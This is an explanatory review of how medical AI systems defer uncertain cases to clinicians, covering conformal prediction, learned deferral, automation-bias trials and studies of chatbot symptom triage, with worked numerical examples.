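*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* applies a threshold to chest X-rays of patients who may have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. In a simulation, physicians alone were right on 80.8% of the X-rays and the AI alone on 84.7%. When the AI read each X-ray first and deferred to a physician if it was uncertain, accuracy was 86.9%, and the AI decided up to 79% of cases. Accuracy was 82.4% when the physician read first and the AI decided the cases the physician was unsure about.

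### Learning when a clinician would do better

A threshold hands over cases based only on the machine's uncertainty. If a scan is too faint for anyone to read, sending it to a radiologist takes time and may not help. *Learned deferral* uses past cases to estimate whether the clinician or the machine is more likely to be right.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research, is an early medical example of a system that learns when to hand cases back to clinicians. It learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis in each past case. Suppose that on past mammograms with scores near 0.5, the AI was right 70% of the time and radiologists 88%. CoDoC would send new mammograms with similar scores to a radiologist. If the AI was right on 99.5% of past mammograms with scores near zero and radiologists on 98%, CoDoC would use the AI's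 reading for new mammograms with scores in that range.

On a large set of past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each image and an arbitrator settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers than that procedure and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI tools. For the other two, no deferral strategy could have improved results significantly. All these results come from combining old records, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

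Learned deferral works best when people and machines are good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at detecting early liver scarring. A system that divided the scans between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

The fallback can also be another model. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) used BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text, to find sentences that report side effects of drugs. It trained a logistic regression to predict BioBERT's errors from 18 features, such as BioBERT's confidence, the length of the sentence and words like "induced". It sent a sentence to GPT-5-nano, a general language model, when the predicted risk of error was above the cut-off that gave the best combined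 result.

The larger model did worse overall, with an F1 score of 0.765 compared with BioBERT's 0.911. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found. Deferring 7% of sentences to the larger model still raised the score to 0.928. However, a plain confidence threshold reached 0.921, and Kondadadi and Ortega say that differences below 0.01 may be due to chance with only 500 test sentences, so the extra features may have added nothing.

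A poorly designed deferral rule can also hand over too many cases. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two learned deferral rules for detecting fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the rule that accounted for the model's uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, while the one that ignored it deferred 69%.

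### Conformal prediction

A system that can't settle on one diagnosis may still rule some out. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set of possible answers. The clinic chooses the *guaranteed hit rate* in advance, which is the share of patients whose true diagnosis will be in the set.

Suppose a skin clinic has a model that splits a probability of 100% among eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. The clinic also has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses whose records the developers did not use in training. For each patient, the clinic calculates a score by subtracting the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A score of 0.05 means the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 95%, and a score of 0.90 means it gave it only 10%.

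The clinic then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. To guarantee a hit rate of 90%, it takes the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For a hit rate of 95%, it takes the 95th score. If that score is 0.90, the threshold falls to 10% and the sets grow.

| New patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Set at 90% | Set at 95% |
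|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 11% | 4% | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis |
| B | 50% | 38% | 12% | Eczema, psoriasis | All three |

The guarantee holds because, if a new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This is true even if the model is badly calibrated, though a poor model gives large sets. A simple deferral rule is for the system to answer when the set contains one diagnosis and otherwise pass the patient and the set to a doctor.

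Conformal prediction is appealing partly because doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses. But Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, warns that the details of what the method provides can get lost. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% set containing diseases B and D means the disease is B or D with 95% probability. The guarantee is weaker, because it is an average over all patients. A clinic could reach 90% overall if the sets included the right diagnosis for 97% of 800 straightforward patients but only 62% of 200 difficult ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) notes that most applications of the method don't address failures in difficult groups.

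*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions how useful the guarantee is when a clinic has few past patients to calibrate on. The promised rate is also an average over all the samples the clinic might have drawn. With 99 past patients and a target of 90%, the true rate usually falls between about 84% and 95%. With 19, there is about a one in twelve chance that the true rate is below 80%. Hospitals often have this few confirmed cases of a rare disease.

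### StratCP: acting on some patients and deferring the rest

The averaging is a particular problem for deferral because the deferred patients are mostly the difficult ones. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that addresses this by giving separate guarantees for the patients the clinic acts on and the patients it defers. It works on a finished model without retraining.

The method first picks patients for immediate action while limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong calls among those it picks. Each proposed diagnosis gets a *p-value*. In the standard calculation, the clinic counts the past patients for whom the diagnosis would have been wrong and the model was at least as confident as it is about the new patient. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the total number of past patients plus one. With 399 past patients and 11 such errors,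 the p-value is 12/400, or 0.03.

Suppose a clinic accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and has ten new patients. Five have p-values of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.03 and 0.06, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. If the clinic acts on the first four, it should expect at most about 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 wrong calls, which is 7.5% of four. Adding the fifth patient raises this to 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, which is 12% of five and over the limit. The clinic therefore acts on four patients and defers six.

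For those six, StratCP builds conformal sets using only past patients whom the same rule would have deferred. The guarantee then applies to the difficult patients the doctor is reviewing. An optional step uses medical guidelines to group related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, so that a set is less likely to mix unrelated conditions.

In a test on 39 eye conditions with a 5% error limit, StratCP acted on an average of 119.2 patients and was wrong on 4.8% of them. Standard conformal prediction acted on 97.5 patients and was wrong on 4.0%. StratCP acted on about 22 more patients by using more of the permitted error, which added roughly two wrong calls.

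StratCP's advantage was clearer in brain tumours. When it identified a mutation in the IDH gene from ordinary tissue slides, 4.6% of its positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method, which exceeded the limit. When it picked patients who would survive at least 18 months, it was right about 95.4% of those it chose, compared with 77.7% for a simple confidence threshold.

These guarantees need labelled cases from the hospital that will use the model. They no longer hold if the hospital's patient population changes, though adaptive versions of conformal prediction keep adjusting as outcomes arrive. They cover the model's predictions and prediction sets, but not what a doctor does with them.

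### When the remaining answers get worse

Deferring uncertain cases should make the remaining answers more accurate. In the intensive-care study by Lechuga López and colleagues, which covers 25 conditions, it made them worse on average. Besides the fall in AUROC from 0.739 to 0.705, the average AUPRC, which is high when a model finds sick patients with few false alarms, fell from 0.449 to 0.396. Results for individual conditions varied widely:

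| Condition | Share of patients in training data | AUROC, all cases | AUROC with abstention | AUPRC, all cases | AUPRC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.789 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.703 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.198 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 11% | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.609 | 0.648 |
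| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.432 | 0.075 |

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to poor calibration for rare conditions. In all three models that combined X-rays with patient records, conditions with worse calibration among patients who had them also did worse under abstention. Conduction disorders did well despite being rare. A model using only chest X-rays recognised them with an AUROC of 0.814, possibly because pacemakers are visible on the images.

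How the models measured uncertainty may also explain part of the fall. They treated a case as most uncertain when its predicted probability was closest to 50%. For a rare condition, those are often the patients with the highest predicted risk. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke. The model gives 60 of them probabilities between 30% and 60%, and gives the other 20 a probability of 2%, the same as most healthy patients. If the system defers everyone above 20%, doctors see 60 of the stroke patients, which is what a hospital would want. But the model can't distinguish the 20 who remain from most healthy patients, so its AUROC on the cases it keeps drops to about 0.5.

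A falling score therefore doesn't prove that the system sent the wrong patients to doctors. The serious failures are the 20 patients whom the system cleared without sending them to a doctor. A hospital testing deferral should count such patients directly for each condition.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed success. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUPRC under abstention from 0.396 to 0.532 and also raised the AUROC, as described above, but the improvement for individual conditions was rarely statistically significant. *Temperature scaling*, which corrects a model's confidence by dividing all its logits by the same number, left the AUROC under abstention at 0.705. This is expected for a yes-or-no question, because the correction changes the probabilities but not which cases are closest to 50%.

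Separate error limits for each condition may work better than one shared limit. *Act or Defer*, a version of the StratCP study that uses health records, reports that the method kept false discoveries within the limits for each class and that the gains were largest for rarer and higher-stakes classes.

### What clinicians did when the model deferred

Jabbour and colleagues studied the clinicians separately from the problem of choosing cases. They recruited 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states, about three-quarters physicians and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). These can occur together, so the clinicians had to decide separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

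The researchers wrote case descriptions of 45 real patients, each with a history, test results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the diagnosis. An AI model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. About 11% of those 28 were correct, while the remaining 107 had an average accuracy of 91%.

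Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, at least one prediction was among the 28. A random half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28. These are the results for the decisions to which the 28 predictions applied:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
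|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians both to give unneeded treatments and to miss needed ones. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal but did not reduce missed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. The study reports no significance test for the improvement in accuracy from 50% to 55%.

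Clinicians may have read the deferral as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring participants to select a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Selecting the statement may not have changed how participants interpreted deferrals later.

The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees high scores for heart failure and COPD has an explanation for the breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when predictions were missing (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17).

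Most of the harm occurred among clinicians new to decision-support tools. Among the 181 who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its original 61%. These subgroup results were exploratory and not tested for significance. The experienced group also started with a higher rate, so the two groups ended only six points apart.

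Experienced users were older and more often physicians, which could explain some of the difference. But being a physician doesn't seem to be enough. Physicians as a whole lost 10 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained only 2 when the model deferred. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 and regained 13, but the rate of missed treatments stayed above its starting point by about the same amount in both groups.

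The study was an online survey that took about 20 minutes. Participants couldn't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected comparisons with that baseline. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which AI predictions to withhold. A hospital couldn't do this, so its deferrals would be far less accurate, with more correct predictions withheld and more wrong ones shown.

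### What this means for simulated results

In most evaluations of deferral, including those of CoDoC and the chest X-ray system, clinicians never see the AI defer. Researchers collect separate decisions from the AI and from clinicians, then use the clinician's recorded decision wherever the AI would have deferred. This assumes that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would without the AI. Under that assumption, clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would have missed 31% of needed treatments, but they actually missed 42%.

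In the chest X-ray simulation, if physicians were 7 points less accurate on the 21% of X-rays the AI deferred, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points, from 86.9% to 85.4%. The combined system would still be well above physicians alone, at 80.8%, but would lose most of its advantage over the AI alone, at 84.7%.

The loss may be smaller when a system hands over the whole case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in that experiment. When all the output is hidden, there is no partial list to distract people. CoDoC makes the same all-or-nothing choice, so the new result casts less doubt on it than on tools that withhold one score out of several.

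Breast screening offers some evidence from real use. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study in which AI excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only the remaining third. The programme found 15% more cancers and recalled almost 15% more women for further tests, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. Radiologists in such a programme know that the AI didn't clear any of the mammograms they see, which could make them readier to recall a woman. Deferral would then have the opposite effect on clinicians from the one it had with respiratory failure.

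### Wrong advice and automation bias

The usual alternative to deferral is to show clinicians every answer and rely on them to reject the bad ones. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people aren't always effective and consistent reviewers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

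Physicians given advice that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference in diagnostic reasoning on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

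The trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point difference was harm from the errors. Good advice may have raised the control group well above what physicians could achieve alone, in which case part of the difference was help that the other group didn't get. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment measured the harm more directly by comparing wrong predictions with no predictions, and found a fall from 62% to 50%.

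It is also debatable whether following a machine's advice is a bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu proposed a framework in 2026 that bases the relationship between clinicians and AI on performance. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time, the doctor does best by always following the tool, unless the doctor can tell which of its answers are wrong. This sensible habit looks reckless in a trial where the tool is wrong in half of the cases. But doctors get less practice at catching errors when errors are rare, and a habit that works on average doesn't protect the patients whose cases the tool gets wrong.

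Deferral is meant to resolve this conflict by telling doctors when to rely on themselves. Jabbour and colleagues cite Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu for the idea that deferral preserves clinicians' autonomy when the AI is wrong or uncertain. But the results of Jabbour's study suggest that withholding a prediction doesn't fully restore clinicians' independence.

### Withholding, showing or flagging a doubtful answer

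Withholding a wrong prediction still looks better than showing it. At the rates in the experiment, withholding wrong predictions in 100 decisions where the patient needs a treatment and 100 where the patient doesn't would prevent 14 unneeded treatments and add one missed treatment. Showing the predictions would be better only if a missed treatment were more than 14 times as harmful as an unneeded one, and the one extra missed treatment could easily be due to chance.

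Compared with having no AI, however, deferral adds 11 missed treatments and one unneeded treatment on the same 200 decisions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatments may do more harm than unneeded ones in respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

But switching the model off would also remove its good predictions. On the 28 withheld predictions, clinicians were 7 points less accurate than without AI. To make up for the loss, the other 107 would have to improve accuracy by only about 1.8 points, or by 3.1 points if the hospital showed the wrong predictions instead of withholding them. Larger gains are plausible. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI assistance had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it.

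A hospital can also show a doubtful answer with a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average of three other language models. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

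The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference, because the same physicians received both. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too and give the answer a green light, just as all five networks in the Stanford study sometimes agreed with a wrong reading of a head scan. No trial has yet compared warnings with withholding answers.

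Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training to remind clinicians to consider the conditions on which a model defers. Experienced users did better, which gives this some support. A hospital could also withhold all the scores for a patient when one is doubtful, ask clinicians to record their own assessment before they see any scores, or replace "the model defers to you" with an explicit reminder such as "pneumonia not assessed, please check". These changes should take little effort, but they are untested. A hospital could try them on a few dozen past patients before going live. It should count missed treatments separately, because an average accuracy of 55% instead of 62% doesn't show that almost all of the added errors were patients left untreated.

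## Chatbots that tell patients how urgent their symptoms are

A chatbot advising someone at home usually has nobody to pass a doubtful case to, whereas a hospital's AI system can pass it to a clinician who is already treating the patient. OpenAI launched one such chatbot, ChatGPT Health, on 7 January 2026. Its functions include *triage*, which means recommending how soon a user should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. That figure is based on only two illnesses, and tests of newer models have mostly found lower rates.

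### The test of ChatGPT Health

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles to care, or adding a remark such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious. This gave 960 responses.

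Three physicians independently set the correct urgency of each description from clinical guidelines and their own expertise, and they agreed closely. They used four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the descriptions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

On the other half, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right in 93% of responses where the patient should see a doctor within weeks, but in only 35% where the patient could stay at home and 48% where the patient needed the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

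The emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors:

| Responses rated too low | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In one asthma response, the chatbot wrote that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing but didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. In a separate test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses underestimated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing.

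The chatbot's crisis messages were also unreliable. OpenAI's "Help is available" banner, which links some users to the US suicide and crisis line, appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal test results. Patients who had a method in mind were less likely to get the banner than a patient who did not.

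### What the 52% measures

The test required a single choice from four letters and ruled out follow-up questions. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of its real performance. According to Medical Economics, the company also said that the chatbot is built for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on safety.

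Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the original 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same asthma and DKA cases, the error rate varied threefold with the format:

| Style of message | Form of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
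|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The 50% figure overstates the danger. For DKA without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The two language models that scored the answers often counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma case was a clear emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

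The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the asthma description included test results, the six newer models chose the emergency department every time they had to answer with a letter, while ChatGPT Health had rated the urgency too low 13 times out of 16. The crisis banner results don't depend on the disputed scale either, because they are based only on whether the banner appeared.

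### Tests of newer models

The version of ChatGPT Health in the test ran on a small variant of GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk cases too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each figure comes from 50 responses.

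Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that the chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). All 23 answers recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. Each test message contained every fact needed to judge urgency, which real messages often don't.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's own evaluation. Physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, missed danger signs or necessary referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who had written answers with unlimited time and internet access. The evaluation used representative health conversations, so it is weaker evidence about rare emergencies than a test designed around such emergencies.

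### Why these failures are hard to contain

A chest X-ray classifier is designed for one kind of input, and its developers can collect examples of the wrong kinds, but people can type anything into a chatbot, and irrelevant details can affect its answer. In the ChatGPT Health test, the recommended urgency changed in 13% of borderline responses when remarks played down or exaggerated the symptoms, compared with 3% without such remarks. Most of these changes stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

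Patients also decide which facts to give, often without knowing which ones matter. An image-quality check can detect a blurred photograph, but a message that leaves out chest pain may look complete. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that people under-report symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

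Often no clinician sees the chatbot's answer. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms rose in the evening and at night, when many clinics are closed. If the chatbot wrongly advises waiting until the next day, the only person who can catch the error may be the patient, who asked because they didn't know how urgent their symptoms were.

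### Asking for missing facts

The first safeguard is to ask for facts that would change the advice. The system should look for danger signs in the message, ask about the most serious ones it can't rule out, and recommend a level of care once it has the answers. If the message already describes an emergency, the system should tell the person to get emergency help without asking anything else.

Current models often don't ask patients the questions they should. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on messages that revealed a patient's story in up to three stages. In 74 of these messages, the right response was to ask for more information. The models did so 19% of the time, and 34% when they had a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent medical visit too early.

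Some answers contain questions but put them after a lot of other text. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 listed about a dozen symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, then several possible causes, and put its questions at the end, which a dizzy person may not reach.

Asking the user a question can also fail because the user guesses, misunderstands it or gives up. Each extra question delays care if the problem is urgent, so the order of the questions matters.

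### Semantic entropy

A second safeguard is to estimate how uncertain the model is and have it abstain when the uncertainty is high. Asking the model how confident it is is of little use. In the psychiatric test, 96% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites several other medical studies in which models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

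An alternative is to put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers differ. The wording will vary even when the advice is the same, so the comparison has to be between meanings. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can do the grouping. If p_g is the share of answers in group g, the entropy in bits is

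$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g.$$

Suppose a user describes wheezing and the system generates ten answers. Six recommend the emergency department, three recommend a doctor today and one recommends rest. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30.$$

If all ten answers recommended the emergency department in different words, the entropy calculated from their meanings would be zero. Entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 3.32 whether or not the recommendations agreed, because all ten sentences differ. Developers use test cases to choose a threshold for the meaning-based entropy. When the entropy exceeds that threshold, the system asks another question or refers the user to a person.

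The method can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. ChatGPT Health's responses illustrate this, although they came from slightly different messages rather than one repeated message. For asthma without test results, 15 of 16 responses gave the same wrong urgency level, so the entropy is only 0.34. For DKA with test results, 11 responses were right and 5 were wrong, so the entropy is 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the DKA case, where most answers were right, but not the asthma case.

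*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* supports the same conclusion. One model, AQ, gave the same triage level on all three runs for 48 of 50 cases, but at least 13 of its 150 answers were wrong. The other two cases account for at most 6 of those errors, so at least 7 were on cases where all three runs agreed, and no measure of disagreement between runs would have caught them.

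### Fixed rules for danger signs

A fixed escalation rule overrides the model. Clinicians list symptoms, such as chest pain with breathlessness, that always need a particular response. A separate program checks each message for these symptoms and, if it finds any, shows preset advice regardless of what the model wrote. Developers can test the rule thoroughly, and a model update won't change it.

The weak point is recognising the sign in ordinary language. A search for "chest pain" misses "an elephant sitting on my chest" and is triggered by "no chest pain". A language model handles both phrases better but is less predictable. Ramaswamy and colleagues could see that the crisis banner failed but not why. Their method suggests a simple way to test any such rule, which is to add irrelevant facts, such as normal blood results, to a message and confirm that the rule still triggers.

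A list of danger signs also misses emergencies that have none of them. Weilnhammer and colleagues read the chatbots' explanations for the missed psychiatric emergencies and found that the chatbots had often recognised a severe decline but recommended less urgent care because the patient had no active suicidal intent, current violence or other standard sign. A rule could instead cover change over time, for example by escalating any asthma attack that continues after repeated use of an inhaler, but this would cause more false alarms.

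Models sometimes follow established rules without being told to. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* compared three models' ratings with a red, amber and green scheme for cancer patients who phone for advice. The models identified every red case as urgent but rated some less serious complaints as too urgent. But in *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, both models had limited sensitivity to serious causes of back pain. A service therefore can't assume a model will apply the rules for every condition.

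### Do medical language models abstain when they should?

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed important facts from medical exam questions and gave models the option not to answer. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the questions in a sample, but the model abstained on only 13% of those questions. When it abstained, the reviewers agreed with it 71% of the time.

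If all three figures come from the same questions, the 71% is unimpressive, because a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The sample may also be very small, since the percentages are consistent with 49 questions and 7 abstentions.

Adding an explicit option to abstain increased models' uncertainty and abstention more than removing facts did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Tang and Chen cite this study and one by Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) to support the view that abstention is almost unrelated to accuracy. If so, a hospital can't infer from a model's exam results that the model will abstain when it should.

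Tang and Chen propose having the model assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing its answer as text. On medical images, this cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten. Accuracy stayed similar on most tasks but fell on counting cells. Triage has a short list of possible answers, so the approach might work there, but they did not test it on conversations with patients.

A study of children with epilepsy in Uganda had better results. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, had a language model predict which drugs a local physician would prescribe. The system compared its early predictions with real prescriptions and wrote itself new instructions based on its mistakes. It kept five versions of the instructions and used all of them on each new patient. Each version ranks three possible treatments,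 which get 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 of its vote. If the versions count equally, a treatment that all five rank first scores 0.85, and one that three rank first and two rank second scores 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.55.

The system could handle the half of cases it was most confident about with 95% precision, or the most confident quarter with 99%, and defer the rest to a specialist. Precision here means agreement with the physician's prescription, which may not have been the best treatment. The system also had clinicians' notes, only ten drugs to choose from and a record of what the physician decided. A public chatbot lacks these advantages and rarely learns what happened to the user.

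### Referral to a person

In the Ugandan clinics, a specialist reviews deferred cases, but a public chatbot usually defers by telling the user to contact someone. As with the rejected eye photographs in Thailand, this advice protects patients only if they follow it, and they may decide that it is excessive.

A health service that runs its own chatbot can do better by passing the conversation to a nurse, who becomes responsible for replying. The nurse should see the patient's own words as well as the chatbot's conclusion, because automation bias could otherwise lead the nurse to repeat the chatbot's error. The service also needs a default for when no nurse is free, such as telling the patient to seek urgent care elsewhere after a set deadline.

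In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4. A fixed crisis referral message with a working phone number would be more dependable, if the rule that triggers it works.

### Missed emergencies and unnecessary visits

Most triage errors in recent tests overstated the urgency. Such errors made up 97% of wrong answers in the psychiatric test and 88% in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, where models given a standard prompt recognised only 13% of the cases that patients could have managed themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider missed emergencies more serious because patients can die, while excess caution mainly uses up healthcare resources. But Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes,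 so unnecessary visits can harm other patients.

The trade-off depends on how common emergencies are. The table covers 1,000 imaginary users, 20 of whom need urgent care, and uses the error rates from Hua and colleagues' test with the short instruction. "Urgent" includes same-day care as well as the emergency department.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Others sent for urgent care |
|---|---|---|
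| Gemini Pro | 7 of 20 (37.3%) | 59 of 980 (6.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 20 (23.5%) | 81 of 980 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 20 (9.8%) | 162 of 980 (16.5%) |

Switching from Gemini Pro to Claude Haiku 4.5 would add about 8 unnecessary urgent referrals for each extra urgent case found. Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.5 would add about 29 for each further case. These ratios are rough because the test had only 51 urgent messages. Twenty-nine unnecessary visits are probably acceptable to catch one possible heart attack, but probably not to catch a problem that could safely wait until the next morning.

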